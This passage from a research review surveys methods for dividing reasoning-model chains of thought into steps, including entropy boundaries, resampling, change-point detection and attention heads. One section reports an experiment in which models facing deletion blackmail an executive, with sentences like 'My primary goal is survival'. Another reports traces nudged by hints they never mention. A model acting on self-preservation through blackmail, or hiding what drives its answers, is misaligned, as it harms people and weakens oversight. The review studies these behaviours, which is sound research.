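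In code, 80% of the cuts fall in comments, only slightly more than the comments' 74% share of tokens in Liu and colleagues' table. Liu and colleagues consider the 80% striking because they say comments make up only 19% of tokens, but the table gives about 20% as the comments' share of lines. Of the cuts in comments, 91% are in comments that plan the next lines rather than explain earlier ones. The average solution has 14.4 lines and 5.7 steps.

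Liu and colleagues used these steps to train process reward models. To label each step, they sampled eight continuations from its end and counted the step as good if at least one reached a correct answer. They then used the trained reward model to select the best of up to 64 candidate solutions. The stronger of their two mathematical reward models beat two earlier ones, Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM, in three of four comparisons, and its training data cost over 30% less to produce.

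They also used the reward model during generation, to choose among the most likely tokens whenever the solving model's confidence in its top choice fell below the threshold. Compared with always taking the most likely token, this raised accuracy from 77.1% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 25.0% to 28.6% on the harder MATH500 (reported as a relative gain of 14.4%). On two sets of programming problems, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 28.0% and from 19.2% to 19.9%.

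These results are weak evidence that the boundaries themselves are good. The earlier reward models differed in their training data as well as in their steps, and Liu and colleagues did not train a model on the same solutions cut at line breaks. They did test whether it matters where a trained reward model gives its scores. On GSM8K, scoring at five random positions gave 90.2% for the stronger model, against 90.5% at the uncertain tokens. For the weaker model, random positions were better (87.0% against 85.8%). It could still matter where the solutions were cut for training.

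### Surprise and human event boundaries

Stories make it easier to test whether uncertainty matches the boundaries that people perceive. Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, used surprise to divide very long inputs into "events", which the model could store and look up later. A token starts a new event if its surprise exceeds the recent average by a set number of standard deviations. Because the average moves with the text, a passage that is hard to predict throughout does not break into tiny pieces.

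A second stage adjusts these boundaries using attention keys, the vectors an attention head uses to weight each earlier token. Tokens with similar keys tend to receive attention together. For each pair of neighbouring boundaries, the algorithm moves the second to the position between them that best groups similar keys and separates different ones. One measure it uses is modularity, which compares the similarity within a group with the similarity expected by chance.

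Fountas and colleagues compared the results with events that people had marked in three podcasts. The surprise-based boundaries were closer to the human ones than fixed-interval boundaries were. Keys were also more similar within the events people marked than within random segments, and events cut by surprise alone scored about as well as the human ones.

Adjusted events scored higher than human events on this similarity, so it cannot be used to measure agreement with people. Boundaries can also score well without being based on surprise. Fountas and colleagues also applied the adjustment to blocks of equal length in a collection of English books. For all three models they tested, the adjusted blocks scored better than unadjusted surprise-based boundaries on two of three measures of grouping, although adjusted surprise-based boundaries did best overall.

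As in the GPT-3 experiment by Michelmann and colleagues, the model read text that someone else had written. This matters more for surprise, because a story can take a turn to which the model had assigned a very low probability. When a model writes its own trace, it samples each token from its own predictions, so very surprising tokens are rare.

### Adding words and punctuation

Several later methods restrict which uncertain tokens count as boundaries. *PRPO* (2026) takes the highest entropy peaks but requires a minimum distance between them. *EntroCoT* (2026) spreads its cuts over the early, middle and late parts of the trace. *More Bang for the Buck* (2025) ignores symbols such as opening brackets, where high entropy gives little information about the reasoning.

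Other restrictions rely on the text rules that uncertainty was supposed to replace. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) starts from the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy, keeps only words such as "thus" and "however", and aligns the cuts with the ends of sentences. *ARES* (2025) counts uncertain tokens rather than cutting at them, and includes only those on a fixed list of reasoning words that a GPT model helped select. The success of methods with such filters is poor evidence that entropy alone can find boundaries.

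In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine the two signals more openly. They wanted to train a model to abandon promising lines of reasoning less often, so they needed to find where it switches from one line to another. They count a blank line in the trace as a switch if the next paragraph starts with one of nine phrases, such as "alternatively" or "another approach", or if entropy is above a threshold on both sides of the blank line. The entropy condition can catch switches that have no marker phrase. In one geometry problem, the model had made little progress with angles and arcs and turned to coordinates with the words "Let me think about the coordinates". That paragraph doesn't start with any of the nine phrases, but entropy rose sharply around the blank line.

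Peng and colleagues sampled 60 responses per model and chose the lowest threshold at which at least 80% of the detected boundaries were genuine changes of direction. People judged the clear cases, and a language model judged the ambiguous ones. The thresholds ranged from 1.3 for two Qwen3 models to 2.2 for the smallest model. An entropy of 1.3 corresponds to a choice among three or four equally likely tokens, and 2.2 corresponds to a choice among nine.

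This is some of the best evidence that uncertainty can separate major boundaries from minor ones. Hwang and colleagues found that only about a third of blank lines marked any transition, so 80% is high, even allowing for the different models and judges. But the 80% is the threshold's precision, and Peng and colleagues do not report how many genuine switches the threshold misses. They also chose the threshold on the same responses they used to measure its precision.

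They also retrained the models with one signal removed at a time. On MATH500, the original Qwen3-8B used 4,724 tokens per problem. Training cut this to 2,139 with both signals, 3,528 with entropy alone, and 3,642 with phrases alone. Accuracy stayed between 93.0% and 93.4% in all three cases. The two signals seem to find different switches, but removing one also leaves fewer switches to train on, which could explain part of the difference.

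### Uncertainty about the answer

These methods all measure uncertainty about the next token of the reasoning. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) instead measured uncertainty about the final answer. After each step, they interrupted the model, prompted it to answer at once, and averaged the entropy over the tokens of that interim answer. The two measures need not rise and fall together, because a model can assign high probability to one answer while spreading probability over many ways to phrase its next sentence.

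Reasoning traces for 100 problems from mathematics, coding, science and logic showed an uncertain region followed by an abrupt move to a confident one. The move came about a third of the way through the trace on easy problems and slightly after the middle on hard ones. For one model, interim answers were right less than 20% of the time before the move and more than 60% after it.

The average curve may make the change look sharper than it is, because Xu and colleagues aligned the traces at each one's steepest fall in entropy before averaging them. Even random curves each have a steepest fall somewhere, so their average would also drop at that point. Xu and colleagues also show individual traces with abrupt changes, which are better evidence of a sharp change.

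To detect the change while the model is still writing, they use CUSUM, a method from the 1950s for noticing that a process has shifted. They first estimate how entropy is distributed in each region. For every new step, they then compute Z, the logarithm of how much more likely the observed entropy is in the confident region than in the uncertain one. A running score adds up these values but never falls below zero:

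S(new) = max(0, S(old) + Z)

The detector reports a change when S reaches a threshold. With invented values and a threshold of 3, it works like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.2 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The single confident reading at step 3 is not enough to trigger the detector. The score rises above zero for good at step 5, and the detector reports the change at step 7. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but lengthen the delay.

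Xu and colleagues used the detector to stop reasoning early. Averaged over three models and three sets of problems, this cut token use by about 10% and lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 63.1%. Two earlier stopping rules lowered it to 59.8% and 58.7%. The detector's usefulness does not prove that the change is abrupt, because a gradual fall in entropy would also push the score over the threshold. The detector also finds at most one boundary per trace and does not divide the reasoning on either side of it. This boundary is similar to the commitment boundary, where confidence in an answer rises most.

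### Does the pattern survive a different cut?

Researchers can also measure uncertainty within steps that they have divided by another rule. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) started from a hypothesis in linguistics that speakers spread information evenly to avoid overloading listeners. They divided traces at blank lines and used the average token entropy of each step as its information density. For each trace, they calculated the variance of density over the whole trace and counted the jumps between neighbouring steps that were more than three standard deviations from the mean change.

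They sampled five traces per problem and compared the accuracy of the traces with the highest and lowest scores. Good traces tended to be smooth locally but uneven overall, typically with high entropy early and low entropy near the end. For one 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, choosing the smoothest trace gave 53% accuracy and choosing the least smooth gave 27%.

Gwak and colleagues repeated the analysis with blocks of 2,048 tokens and with steps that start at words such as "But" and "Wait", and they describe the pattern as robust. The next table shows how often each half of the pattern holds across the nine combinations of three models and three mathematics competitions.

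| Steps | Smoother traces do better | More uneven traces do better |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Blocks of 2,048 tokens | 0 of 9 (all ties) | 8 of 9 |
| Marker words | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 (2 ties) |

The ties occur because, among ten or fewer changes, none can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. A trace therefore needs at least 12 blocks, or over 22,500 tokens, before any jump can count, and most shorter traces would have been equally smooth by definition. The local pattern thus holds under the one alternative that could test it, while the global pattern depends more on where the steps begin. Each competition has only about 30 problems, so some of these differences amount to one or two answers.

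To analyse existing solutions, *InfoDensity* (2026) measures entropy over the text between blank lines. For reinforcement learning, it uses blocks of 50 tokens instead, because a model may format its text irregularly while exploring new behaviour.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a model writes "Call the second runner Maya". If ten names were equally likely, the entropy at "Maya" would be 2.3, higher than any of the SteadyThought thresholds. But the choice of name doesn't affect the argument, and the sentence continues the same thought. The same applies to the choice of 37 in "take a prime, say 37".

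Models are often uncertain at tokens that don't steer the reasoning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares high-entropy tokens, the top 30% by entropy, with planning tokens, which are tokens in phrases that steer the reasoning, such as "let's try a different approach". More than half of the planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others had high entropy only because there were different ways to phrase a sentence or write a calculation. The planning phrases came from an automatically built list that was not meant to be complete, so the true overlap may be larger, but probably not large enough for entropy alone to identify planning tokens reliably.

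A model can also be unsure of a numerical result that matters, which may be why AdaptiveStep cuts so often in formulas. Wang, Yu and colleagues, however, found parts of mathematical expressions among the most predictable tokens. The two studies used different models, and a group of tokens that is predictable on average can still include many of the least certain ones. A cut after a doubtful result is useful for a reward model, since an error may have just occurred, but a new thought doesn't necessarily begin there.

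In the opposite case, the model can predict the boundary. A model that has learned to check every result might give "Wait" a probability of 0.95 after "So the total is 76." If one other token has the remaining 0.05, the entropy is only 0.2, and neither entropy nor surprise would mark the start of the check. SteadyThought would probably miss it too, since "wait" is not among its nine phrases. Missing it is an error if the goal is to find individual checks, but correct if the goal is to find changes of strategy, because most passages that open with "Wait" only recheck a claim, as Lee and colleagues found. "Wait" has high entropy on average in Qwen3-8B, but the average doesn't show how often it is predictable.

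Entropy alone doesn't distinguish a choice of wording from a choice that changes the course of the reasoning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which may both be likely at the same position without changing what follows. It therefore uses entropy only to find candidate forks. At each candidate, it substitutes other tokens, lets the model continue, and keeps the position as a fork only if the substitution changes the outcome.

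## Steps defined by their effect on the answer

Researchers can also replace whole sentences. They cut a finished trace just before a sentence and let the model continue from there to a new answer. Each continuation is called a rollout, and drawing many rollouts from the same point is called resampling. If the answers change when the sentence is removed, the sentence affected the result, so resampling is one way to look for units defined by their effect on the answer.

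### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and picked ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. (If a model always solves a problem, there is little for any one sentence to change.) They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, 20 in all, and measured every sentence S as follows:

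1. Keep the trace up to and including S, draw 100 rollouts, and record the final answers.
2. Keep the trace only up to the sentence before S and draw 100 more. Each of these rollouts starts with a replacement sentence, T.
3. Discard the rollouts in which T means much the same as S. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. This was the median similarity between originals and replacements, so about half of the replacements count as different.
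4. Compare the remaining answers from the second set with the answers from the first.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

The sum runs over all answers a. The counterfactual importance of S is D(p ‖ q), where p is the distribution of answers when S is replaced by something with a different meaning and q is the distribution when S is kept.

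In the ticket problem, the correct total was 48 euros, and a model that forgot the children's discount got 60. With invented figures, the sentence "Wait, children pay half" might give these results:

| Rollouts | Answer 48 | Answer 60 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that keep the sentence | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 100 that replace it | 56% | 39% | 5% |
| The 60 of those whose replacement differs in meaning | 40% | 55% | 5% |

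The importance is 0.40 × log(0.40/0.80) + 0.55 × log(0.55/0.15) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.05), which is about 0.44 with natural logarithms. Without the filter, the importance would be 0.17, because 40 of the rollouts still mentioned the discount in similar words.

The filter leaves few rollouts when the model almost always writes the same thing at a given point. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores based on fewer than about ten are unreliable. Such scores are also too high on average, because two small samples differ by chance even if they come from the same distribution. With three possible answers and 100 rollouts that keep the sentence, a sentence with no effect would score about 0.03 if 50 replacements passed the filter and about 0.11 if ten did.

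### Forced answers give a different ranking

An older method that uses less compute is to interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues also tried this. After each sentence, they added "Therefore, the final answer is" and an opening box for the answer, sampled 100 answers, and measured how much the distribution of answers had changed since the previous sentence.

To compare the methods, they had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight categories. The four most common were active computation (33% of sentences), fact retrieval (20%), plan generation (16%) and uncertainty management (14%), which includes doubt and backtracking. The others were problem setup, result consolidation, self-checking and stating the final answer.

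Forced answers changed most after computation sentences. Counterfactual importance was highest for plan generation and uncertainty management, and lower for computation and fact retrieval. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same contrast.

The ticket trace suggests why. A model forced to answer just after "Wait, children pay half" has not worked out the new total, so it may still say 60 or guess. It can say 48 only after writing 3 × 12 + 2 × 6 = 48, so forced answering attributes the answer to the calculation. Under resampling, nearly every rollout that includes the remark about children goes on to do the calculation, so the remark mostly settles the answer and the calculation adds little. In the paper's own case study, about a base-16 number, forced answering failed to identify the sentence with the highest counterfactual importance.

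Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the result. Computation sentences have fewer replacements that differ in meaning than planning sentences do, so chance should inflate their scores more, yet they score lower. Position may explain part of the result. Early sentences are more likely to change the answer because it is still open, and self-checking sentences, which mostly come in the second half of a trace, also score low. Bogdan and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding everything after the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed.

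Forced answering measures what the model can already answer, while resampling measures which final answer it is likely to reach. Step boundaries based on the two methods could be many sentences apart.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured how a sentence affects later ones. They compared how often a sentence similar to a given later one appeared when the earlier sentence was kept and when the model replaced it. In one trace, the model had to count how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number 488 pages. A sentence planning to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. The remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of each of five later sentences, most of them checks, by 0.25 to 0.32. One could use this measure to group a sentence with the passage it leads to, even if they don't affect the answer. Smaller effects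 are harder to trust, since a difference between two sets of 100 rollouts has a standard error of up to 0.07.

### Replacements the model would not write

Researchers have often edited traces by hand to see the effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written the new text at that point. To make an on-policy edit instead, they sample many possible next sentences from the model and insert one with the desired meaning.

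Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy sentences in a scenario where a model reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The models they used sometimes blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Off-policy sentences, whether written by people, another model, or the same model in a different context, barely changed the rate of blackmail on average. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A second scenario, about whistleblowing, gave similar results.

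According to slides by Macar and colleagues, the model treats the foreign sentence as a mistake or irrelevant, and ignores or overwrites it. The next table shows how often the text just after an insertion continued as if nothing had been added.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
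| From the same model in another context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Sampled on the spot | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The pattern reverses in mathematics, where the model ignored handwritten sentences least and its own sentences most. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does.

In the blackmail scenario, some of the difference between handwritten and sampled sentences may also come from what they say. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere, while a sampled "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea just before it. Under either explanation, a researcher looking for units can't dismiss a step just because replacing it by hand changes nothing, since the model may have corrected for the edit.

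### Hints that leave no single turning point

Defining units by their effects works best if the effects are concentrated in a few places, but another experiment in *Thought Branches* suggests that they are sometimes more spread out.

Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions where the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of the trace after it, and drew 100 rollouts. They repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the end of the trace.

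The longer the pasted text, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with "no single pivot point" in the slides' words. The hint was no longer in the prompt, so its influence had to come through the pasted sentences, each of which slightly favoured the hinted answer. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint, which suggests that the model reconsidered less.

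A serious objection to dividing a trace by its effects is that an effect may build up gradually. If 40 sentences each raise the probability of an answer by two percentage points, no boundary between them is better than any other, and each sentence looks unimportant on its own even though the whole stretch has a large effect.

It is less clear how widely the objection applies. Macar and colleagues chose traces that never mention the hint, which excluded the ones most likely to have a turning point, such as a sentence in which the model decides to trust the professor. A hint is also an outside influence that can affect every sentence, whereas solving a hard mathematics problem may depend on whether the model finds one particular idea.

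### Sudden rises and falls in the chance of success

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, looked for such moments in mathematics. They defined the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model reaches the correct answer if it continues from there, and estimated it from 128 rollouts. They divided each trace into 20 chunks and measured the potential after each one. Their main results come from correct traces for AIME 2024 problems that the model did not always solve.

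An "insight" is a rise in potential of more than 40 percentage points from one chunk to the next, excluding the last two steps. A "tangent" is a fall of at least 30 points, which can be spread over several chunks. A trace has a "late spike" if its potential is still below 5% at the second-to-last point, and it is monotone if no single step lowers the potential by more than 10 points. Only the two Qwen3 models in the table are reasoning models.

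| Pattern | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.1-70B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | 40% | 62% | 46% | 37% | 55% | 36% |
| Tangent | 5% | 9.5% | 33% | 40% | 41% | 18% |
| Late spike | 20% | 14% | 6% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Monotone | 45% | 42% | 15% | 17% | 15% | 36% |

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. The figures support this only loosely. In a trace of 4,200 tokens, a chunk would hold about 210 tokens, or seven sentences, so a rise of 40 points from one chunk to the next might still be gradual. The lack of an insight is also not in itself evidence of gradual reasoning, because a trace whose potential never drops below 60% cannot contain an insight by this definition, however sudden its progress.

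Looking only at correct traces also makes rises in potential more common. Suppose the potential is 50% and the model is equally likely to write one of two sentences, which lead to potentials of 80% and 20%. Over all traces, the average stays at 50%. But among the traces that end correctly, 80% contain the first sentence, so their average potential after this point is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. Bachmann and colleagues prove that, in general, the average potential of correct traces never falls from one token to the next, though it does fall within many individual traces.

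Some of the sharp rises come where a reader would expect them. In one geometry problem, the potential rose when Qwen2.5-7B identified a symmetry and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The potential also rose at a simple arithmetic step, although the model had just done harder arithmetic reliably. In a problem about walking speed, a small model gained little from setting up and solving the equations for the speed, which people would find the hard part. It gained much more from substituting the result to find a time.

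The most awkward case for any rule based on sentences comes from a problem about sets of integers, where a boundary falls in the middle of a sentence. Neither a reader nor a rule based on punctuation would put one there. The model had written 2024 as a sum of powers of two, and the last sharp rise came at the word "corresponding", in a sentence that went on to list the values it needed. Bachmann and colleagues suspect that the word committed the model to writing out the values. Without it, the model tended to keep calculating and get them wrong.

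### Finding the change points

Du and colleagues went further by using measured effects to set the boundaries between steps. They cut traces at blank lines and sampled 50 rollouts after each step. They defined the value of a partial trace as the probability that the model, continuing from it, reaches the original trace's answer, and the advantage of a step as the value after it minus the value before it. In the ticket example, with 48 as the original answer, the sentence about children would have an advantage of 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24.

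They prefer advantage to KL divergence because it has a direction and ignores changes among irrelevant answers. Suppose a sentence leaves the probability of the original answer at 50% but swaps the probabilities of two other answers, from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%. Its KL divergence would be 0.42, almost as high as that of the sentence about children, but its advantage would be zero. Which measure is right depends on the research question, since a sentence that moves the model from one wrong answer to another has clearly affected the reasoning.

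With 50 rollouts per step, comparisons between neighbouring steps are unreliable. In the worst case, a difference must be at least 0.28 to have an 80% chance of being detected, and detecting a difference of 0.1 with the same reliability would take about 392 rollouts per step. Du and colleagues therefore assume that the value is piecewise constant, meaning that it stays level for a while and then jumps to a new level. This lets them pool all the rollouts in a level stretch, so a stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts.

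An algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) finds the jumps. It chooses the division with the lowest score, which combines how badly the constant levels fit the data with a penalty for every boundary. Suppose 50 rollouts are run after each of seven successive steps, and 25, 27, 24, 26, 46, 48 and 47 of them reach the original answer. Placing a boundary between the fourth and fifth steps improves the fit by about 43 units of log-likelihood, far more than the penalty of 6 that Du and colleagues used for most of their data. Dividing the first four steps further would improve it by less than 0.1, so the algorithm leaves them together. Du and colleagues set the penalty so that at most 2% of simulated traces with a constant value would get any boundary.

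They call a step consequential if its boundary passes two further tests. The jump must be larger than 0.1 with a probability of at least 95%, and the data must tie it to one step. Of the 17,310 boundaries PELT found, 10,061 passed the first test and 7,563 passed both. The median jump among these was about 0.31. With thinking mode off, only about 2% of the steps in Qwen3-1.7B's answers were consequential. The share was even lower in thinking mode, which makes the model write long traces.

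Du and colleagues' labels for consequential steps are stable. They found the steps using half of the rollouts and checked them on the other half, where 97% to 99% held up, compared with 10% to 36% of steps found by comparing neighbours one pair at a time.

The method assumes that the jumps are sudden, so stability does not prove that they are. Du and colleagues tested the method on simulated traces whose value rose evenly over several steps. It wrongly singled out one step in 81% of traces with a five-step rise and in 67% of those with a ten-step rise. They estimate that 4% to 13% of real traces contain such gradual rises, with the highest figure for thinking mode. The method could also mistake the gradual influence of a hint for a boundary.

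Du and colleagues' data on wrong answers also suggest that long reasoning is more gradual. They call a climb towards an answer sudden if a single step accounts for at least half of it. Without thinking mode, 48% to 56% of wrong answers came from a sudden climb and 39% to 46% from a gradual one. With thinking mode, 24% came from a sudden climb and 59% from a gradual one.

In many correct answers, the model was likely to succeed from the start. With thinking mode on, its chance of success stayed above 50% from the first step onward in 61% of responses. These traces may contain small jumps in that chance, but they give little basis for dividing the reasoning into steps by their effect on the answer.

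A cue in the prompt can have the same result. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about everyday conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. The cue stayed in the prompt, so the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began. Hints had a more gradual effect in *Thought Branches*, where Macar and colleagues removed the hint to see how much of its influence the reasoning text carried. The same trace can therefore show no boundaries or a gradual shift toward the answer, depending on whether the model still sees the cue.

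The two main studies agree only partly on which kinds of step matter. Du and colleagues found that, with thinking mode on, computation and uncertainty management were most often consequential in correct responses, while Bogdan and colleagues had found computation less important than planning. The studies used different models, divided their traces into steps differently and measured different things. Problem difficulty also matters, since uncertainty management ranked first on both sets of AIME problems and computation ranked first on the grade-school problems.

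### Judged and measured importance

If readers could tell which steps matter, researchers could mark boundaries from the text and skip the rollouts. To test this, Du and colleagues asked four language models to rate the advantage of every step and compared the ratings with the consequential steps they had measured.

Each judge's score is its average precision over all levels of recall. Random ratings would score about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential. The measured labels contain noise, so even perfect ratings would reach only about 0.6. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on problems like those in the training data and 0.080 on a separate competition.

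Training helped, but mostly on responses with wrong answers. Du and colleagues trained models, which they call critics, on measured values from the same generator. The critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with wrong answers to familiar kinds of problem, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct responses. Among the 0.5% of steps they rated highest, the stronger critics were right 55% to 60% of the time in wrong responses and 8% to 16% of the time in correct ones.

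Part of this gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise. The consequential steps in correct responses are harder to spot, and they are the ones a reader would most want to find.

The low scores fit the examples from Bachmann and colleagues, in which a model gained more from a routine substitution than from the hard part of a problem. A step's effect depends on what the particular model would have done without it, and the text shows only what the model did. The judges were all language models, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. But it gives little reason to expect boundaries based on effects to match the steps that readers mark.

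### Fixed cuts and redundant steps

In all of these methods, researchers split the chain of thought into steps before measuring each step's effect on the answer. Bogdan et al. and Macar et al. split it into sentences, Du et al. split it at blank lines, and Bachmann et al. split it into 20 chunks. PELT can merge neighbouring steps into longer ones, but it cannot place a boundary inside a step.

One reason to resample at each sentence rather than each token is that it takes less compute. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens needs 14,400 rollouts. If the average rollout is half as long as the trace, that is about 30 million tokens. Resampling 100 times at every token would take nearly 900 million.

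How the text is divided into steps also limits what we can conclude from an effect. If replacing a sentence changes the answer, something in that sentence matters, but it could be a single word or the first part of an idea that spans three sentences. None of the four studies systematically replaces parts of steps, or groups of steps, to find out which.

Steps that the model can reproduce reliably are a further problem. In Du and colleagues' example of evaluating a logical formula, if the model would work out the same part of the formula in every rollout, that step has an advantage of zero, although the answer depends on it. Bachmann and colleagues make the same point about a long multiplication. A low score therefore means that the step was predictable from the text so far, but the model may still need it.

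Redundancy also hides effects. Suppose a model can state that children pay half at either of two points in its reasoning, and always does so at the second if it hasn't at the first. Replacing the first statement doesn't change the answer, because the model makes the statement later. If the first statement stays in, repeating it at the second point doesn't change the answer either. Each sentence looks unimportant when tested alone, but the answer would be wrong if both were missing.

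Macar and colleagues have a partial remedy. They replace a sentence and, if the same idea reappears in the new continuation, resample from that point, repeating until it no longer reappears. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds this takes. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only rollouts in which the idea never reappears.

In the blackmail scenario, all kinds of sentence scored about the same on ordinary counterfactual importance, but on the stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan scored higher than the others. Declarations such as "My primary goal is survival" scored close to zero. They were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after one to four rounds.

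The remedy works only for ideas that reappear later. If an earlier sentence has already made the point, that sentence stays in every rollout, so the later one still scores low. Resampling from before the earlier sentence would remove both, but also everything between them, so the effect could not be attributed to the pair alone.

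## Chunks marked by attention

Resampling can show that a sentence changed the answer, but not how its influence reached the later text. Apart from the last token written, a model can access earlier text only through its attention heads, so their weights are an obvious place to look. One forward pass over a finished trace yields all of them. If later sentences keep attending to the same few earlier ones, those few might mark where larger units of reasoning begin.

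### From token weights to receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues looked for such sentences in the 20 traces they had also resampled. A trace of 4,200 tokens has nearly nine million pairs of tokens, and the model has 1,920 heads, so the researchers condensed each head's weights:

1. They divided the trace into sentences and averaged the weights over all pairs of tokens from two sentences. This leaves one number for each pair of sentences.
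2. For each sentence, they averaged the numbers for all later sentences at least four sentences away. The result is the sentence's score for that head, a measure of how much attention it gets from distant text.
3. They calculated the kurtosis of each head's scores in every trace and averaged it over the traces.

Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values dominate a distribution. With m as the mean score, it is

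K = mean of (x − m)⁴ / [mean of (x − m)²]²

In a trace of 100 sentences, a head with one high-scoring sentence and 99 equally low-scoring ones has a kurtosis of 98. The kurtosis falls to 8.1 with ten high-scoring sentences and to 1 with 50. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads" and mostly use the top 16.

Kurtosis depends on the shape of the distribution of scores, regardless of their size. A head could put 99% of its attention on the question and the last few words, divide the remaining 1% very unevenly among distant sentences, and still count as a receiver head. So a high kurtosis doesn't show that the head passes on much information from the sentences it singles out.

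### What receiver heads attend to

The same heads tend to be receiver heads across different problems. When Bogdan and colleagues split the problems into two halves, a head's kurtosis in one half correlated with its kurtosis in the other at 0.67. Receiver heads also tend to focus attention on the same sentences. Within a trace, the scores from pairs of the top 16 heads correlated at 0.60 on average.

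Randomly chosen heads correlated at 0.45, however, so much of the agreement is common to attention heads in general. Position probably explains some of it. Because a head's weights at each token add up to 1, later tokens have to spread their attention over more text. If a head divided its attention evenly among all the sentences so far, the first sentence in a trace of 120 equal-length sentences would score about three times as high as sentence 100. But tokens also attend more to recent text, which raises the scores of late sentences because all the text after them is nearby.

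Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge both effects. They correct for them only by leaving out pairs of nearby sentences, though in exploratory checks they found no sign that position invalidates their results.

Shuffling the sentences of a trace is one way to separate the effects of position and content. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared attention to real traces with attention to shuffled ones, and counted a gap of at least seven percentage points as a response to content. The gap was 7 to 19 points for DeepSeek-R1 over five tasks, and 7 to 15 for Qwen3-8B. Content therefore affects how much these models attend to their reasoning. But the test measures attention to the trace as a whole, so it can't show whether content or position determines which sentences receiver heads attend to most.

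The favoured sentences are mostly of a few kinds. Receiver heads gave the most attention to planning, uncertainty management and self-checking, and very little to computation. Two later studies of other models found something similar:

- *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the same method to a 7-billion-parameter R1 model and found that many high-scoring sentences planned or reflected on the reasoning.
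- *Attention as a Compass* (2025) cut traces at blank lines and added up the attention each step received from later ones. Most of the high-scoring steps were again planning or self-verification. (A sum favours early steps, since more text comes after them.)

Self-checking had low counterfactual importance, so later text can evidently keep attending to a check that made little difference to the answer.

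The link between attention and measured effects is weak overall. Bogdan and colleagues compared each sentence's receiver-head score with its average effect on later sentences under resampling. The rank correlation was positive in 18 of 20 traces but averaged only 0.22. *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day project by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz on invented court cases, reports a similar correlation of 0.23 between a sentence's average attention and its effect on the verdict. Most of the sentences that mattered received below-average attention, because recent sentences received the most whether or not they mattered.

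The two figures come from different models and slightly different measures. Still, JeaniceK and colleagues averaged attention without selecting receiver heads, so the similarity between the figures raises some doubt about how much selecting them adds. In the court cases they studied, the sentences with the largest effects tended to recall facts rather than make plans, which they attribute to the nature of legal reasoning.

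### Do the heads matter?

If receiver heads help organise reasoning, disabling them should do more damage than disabling other heads. Bogdan and colleagues tested this on 32 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. For comparison, they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers.

| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
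| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
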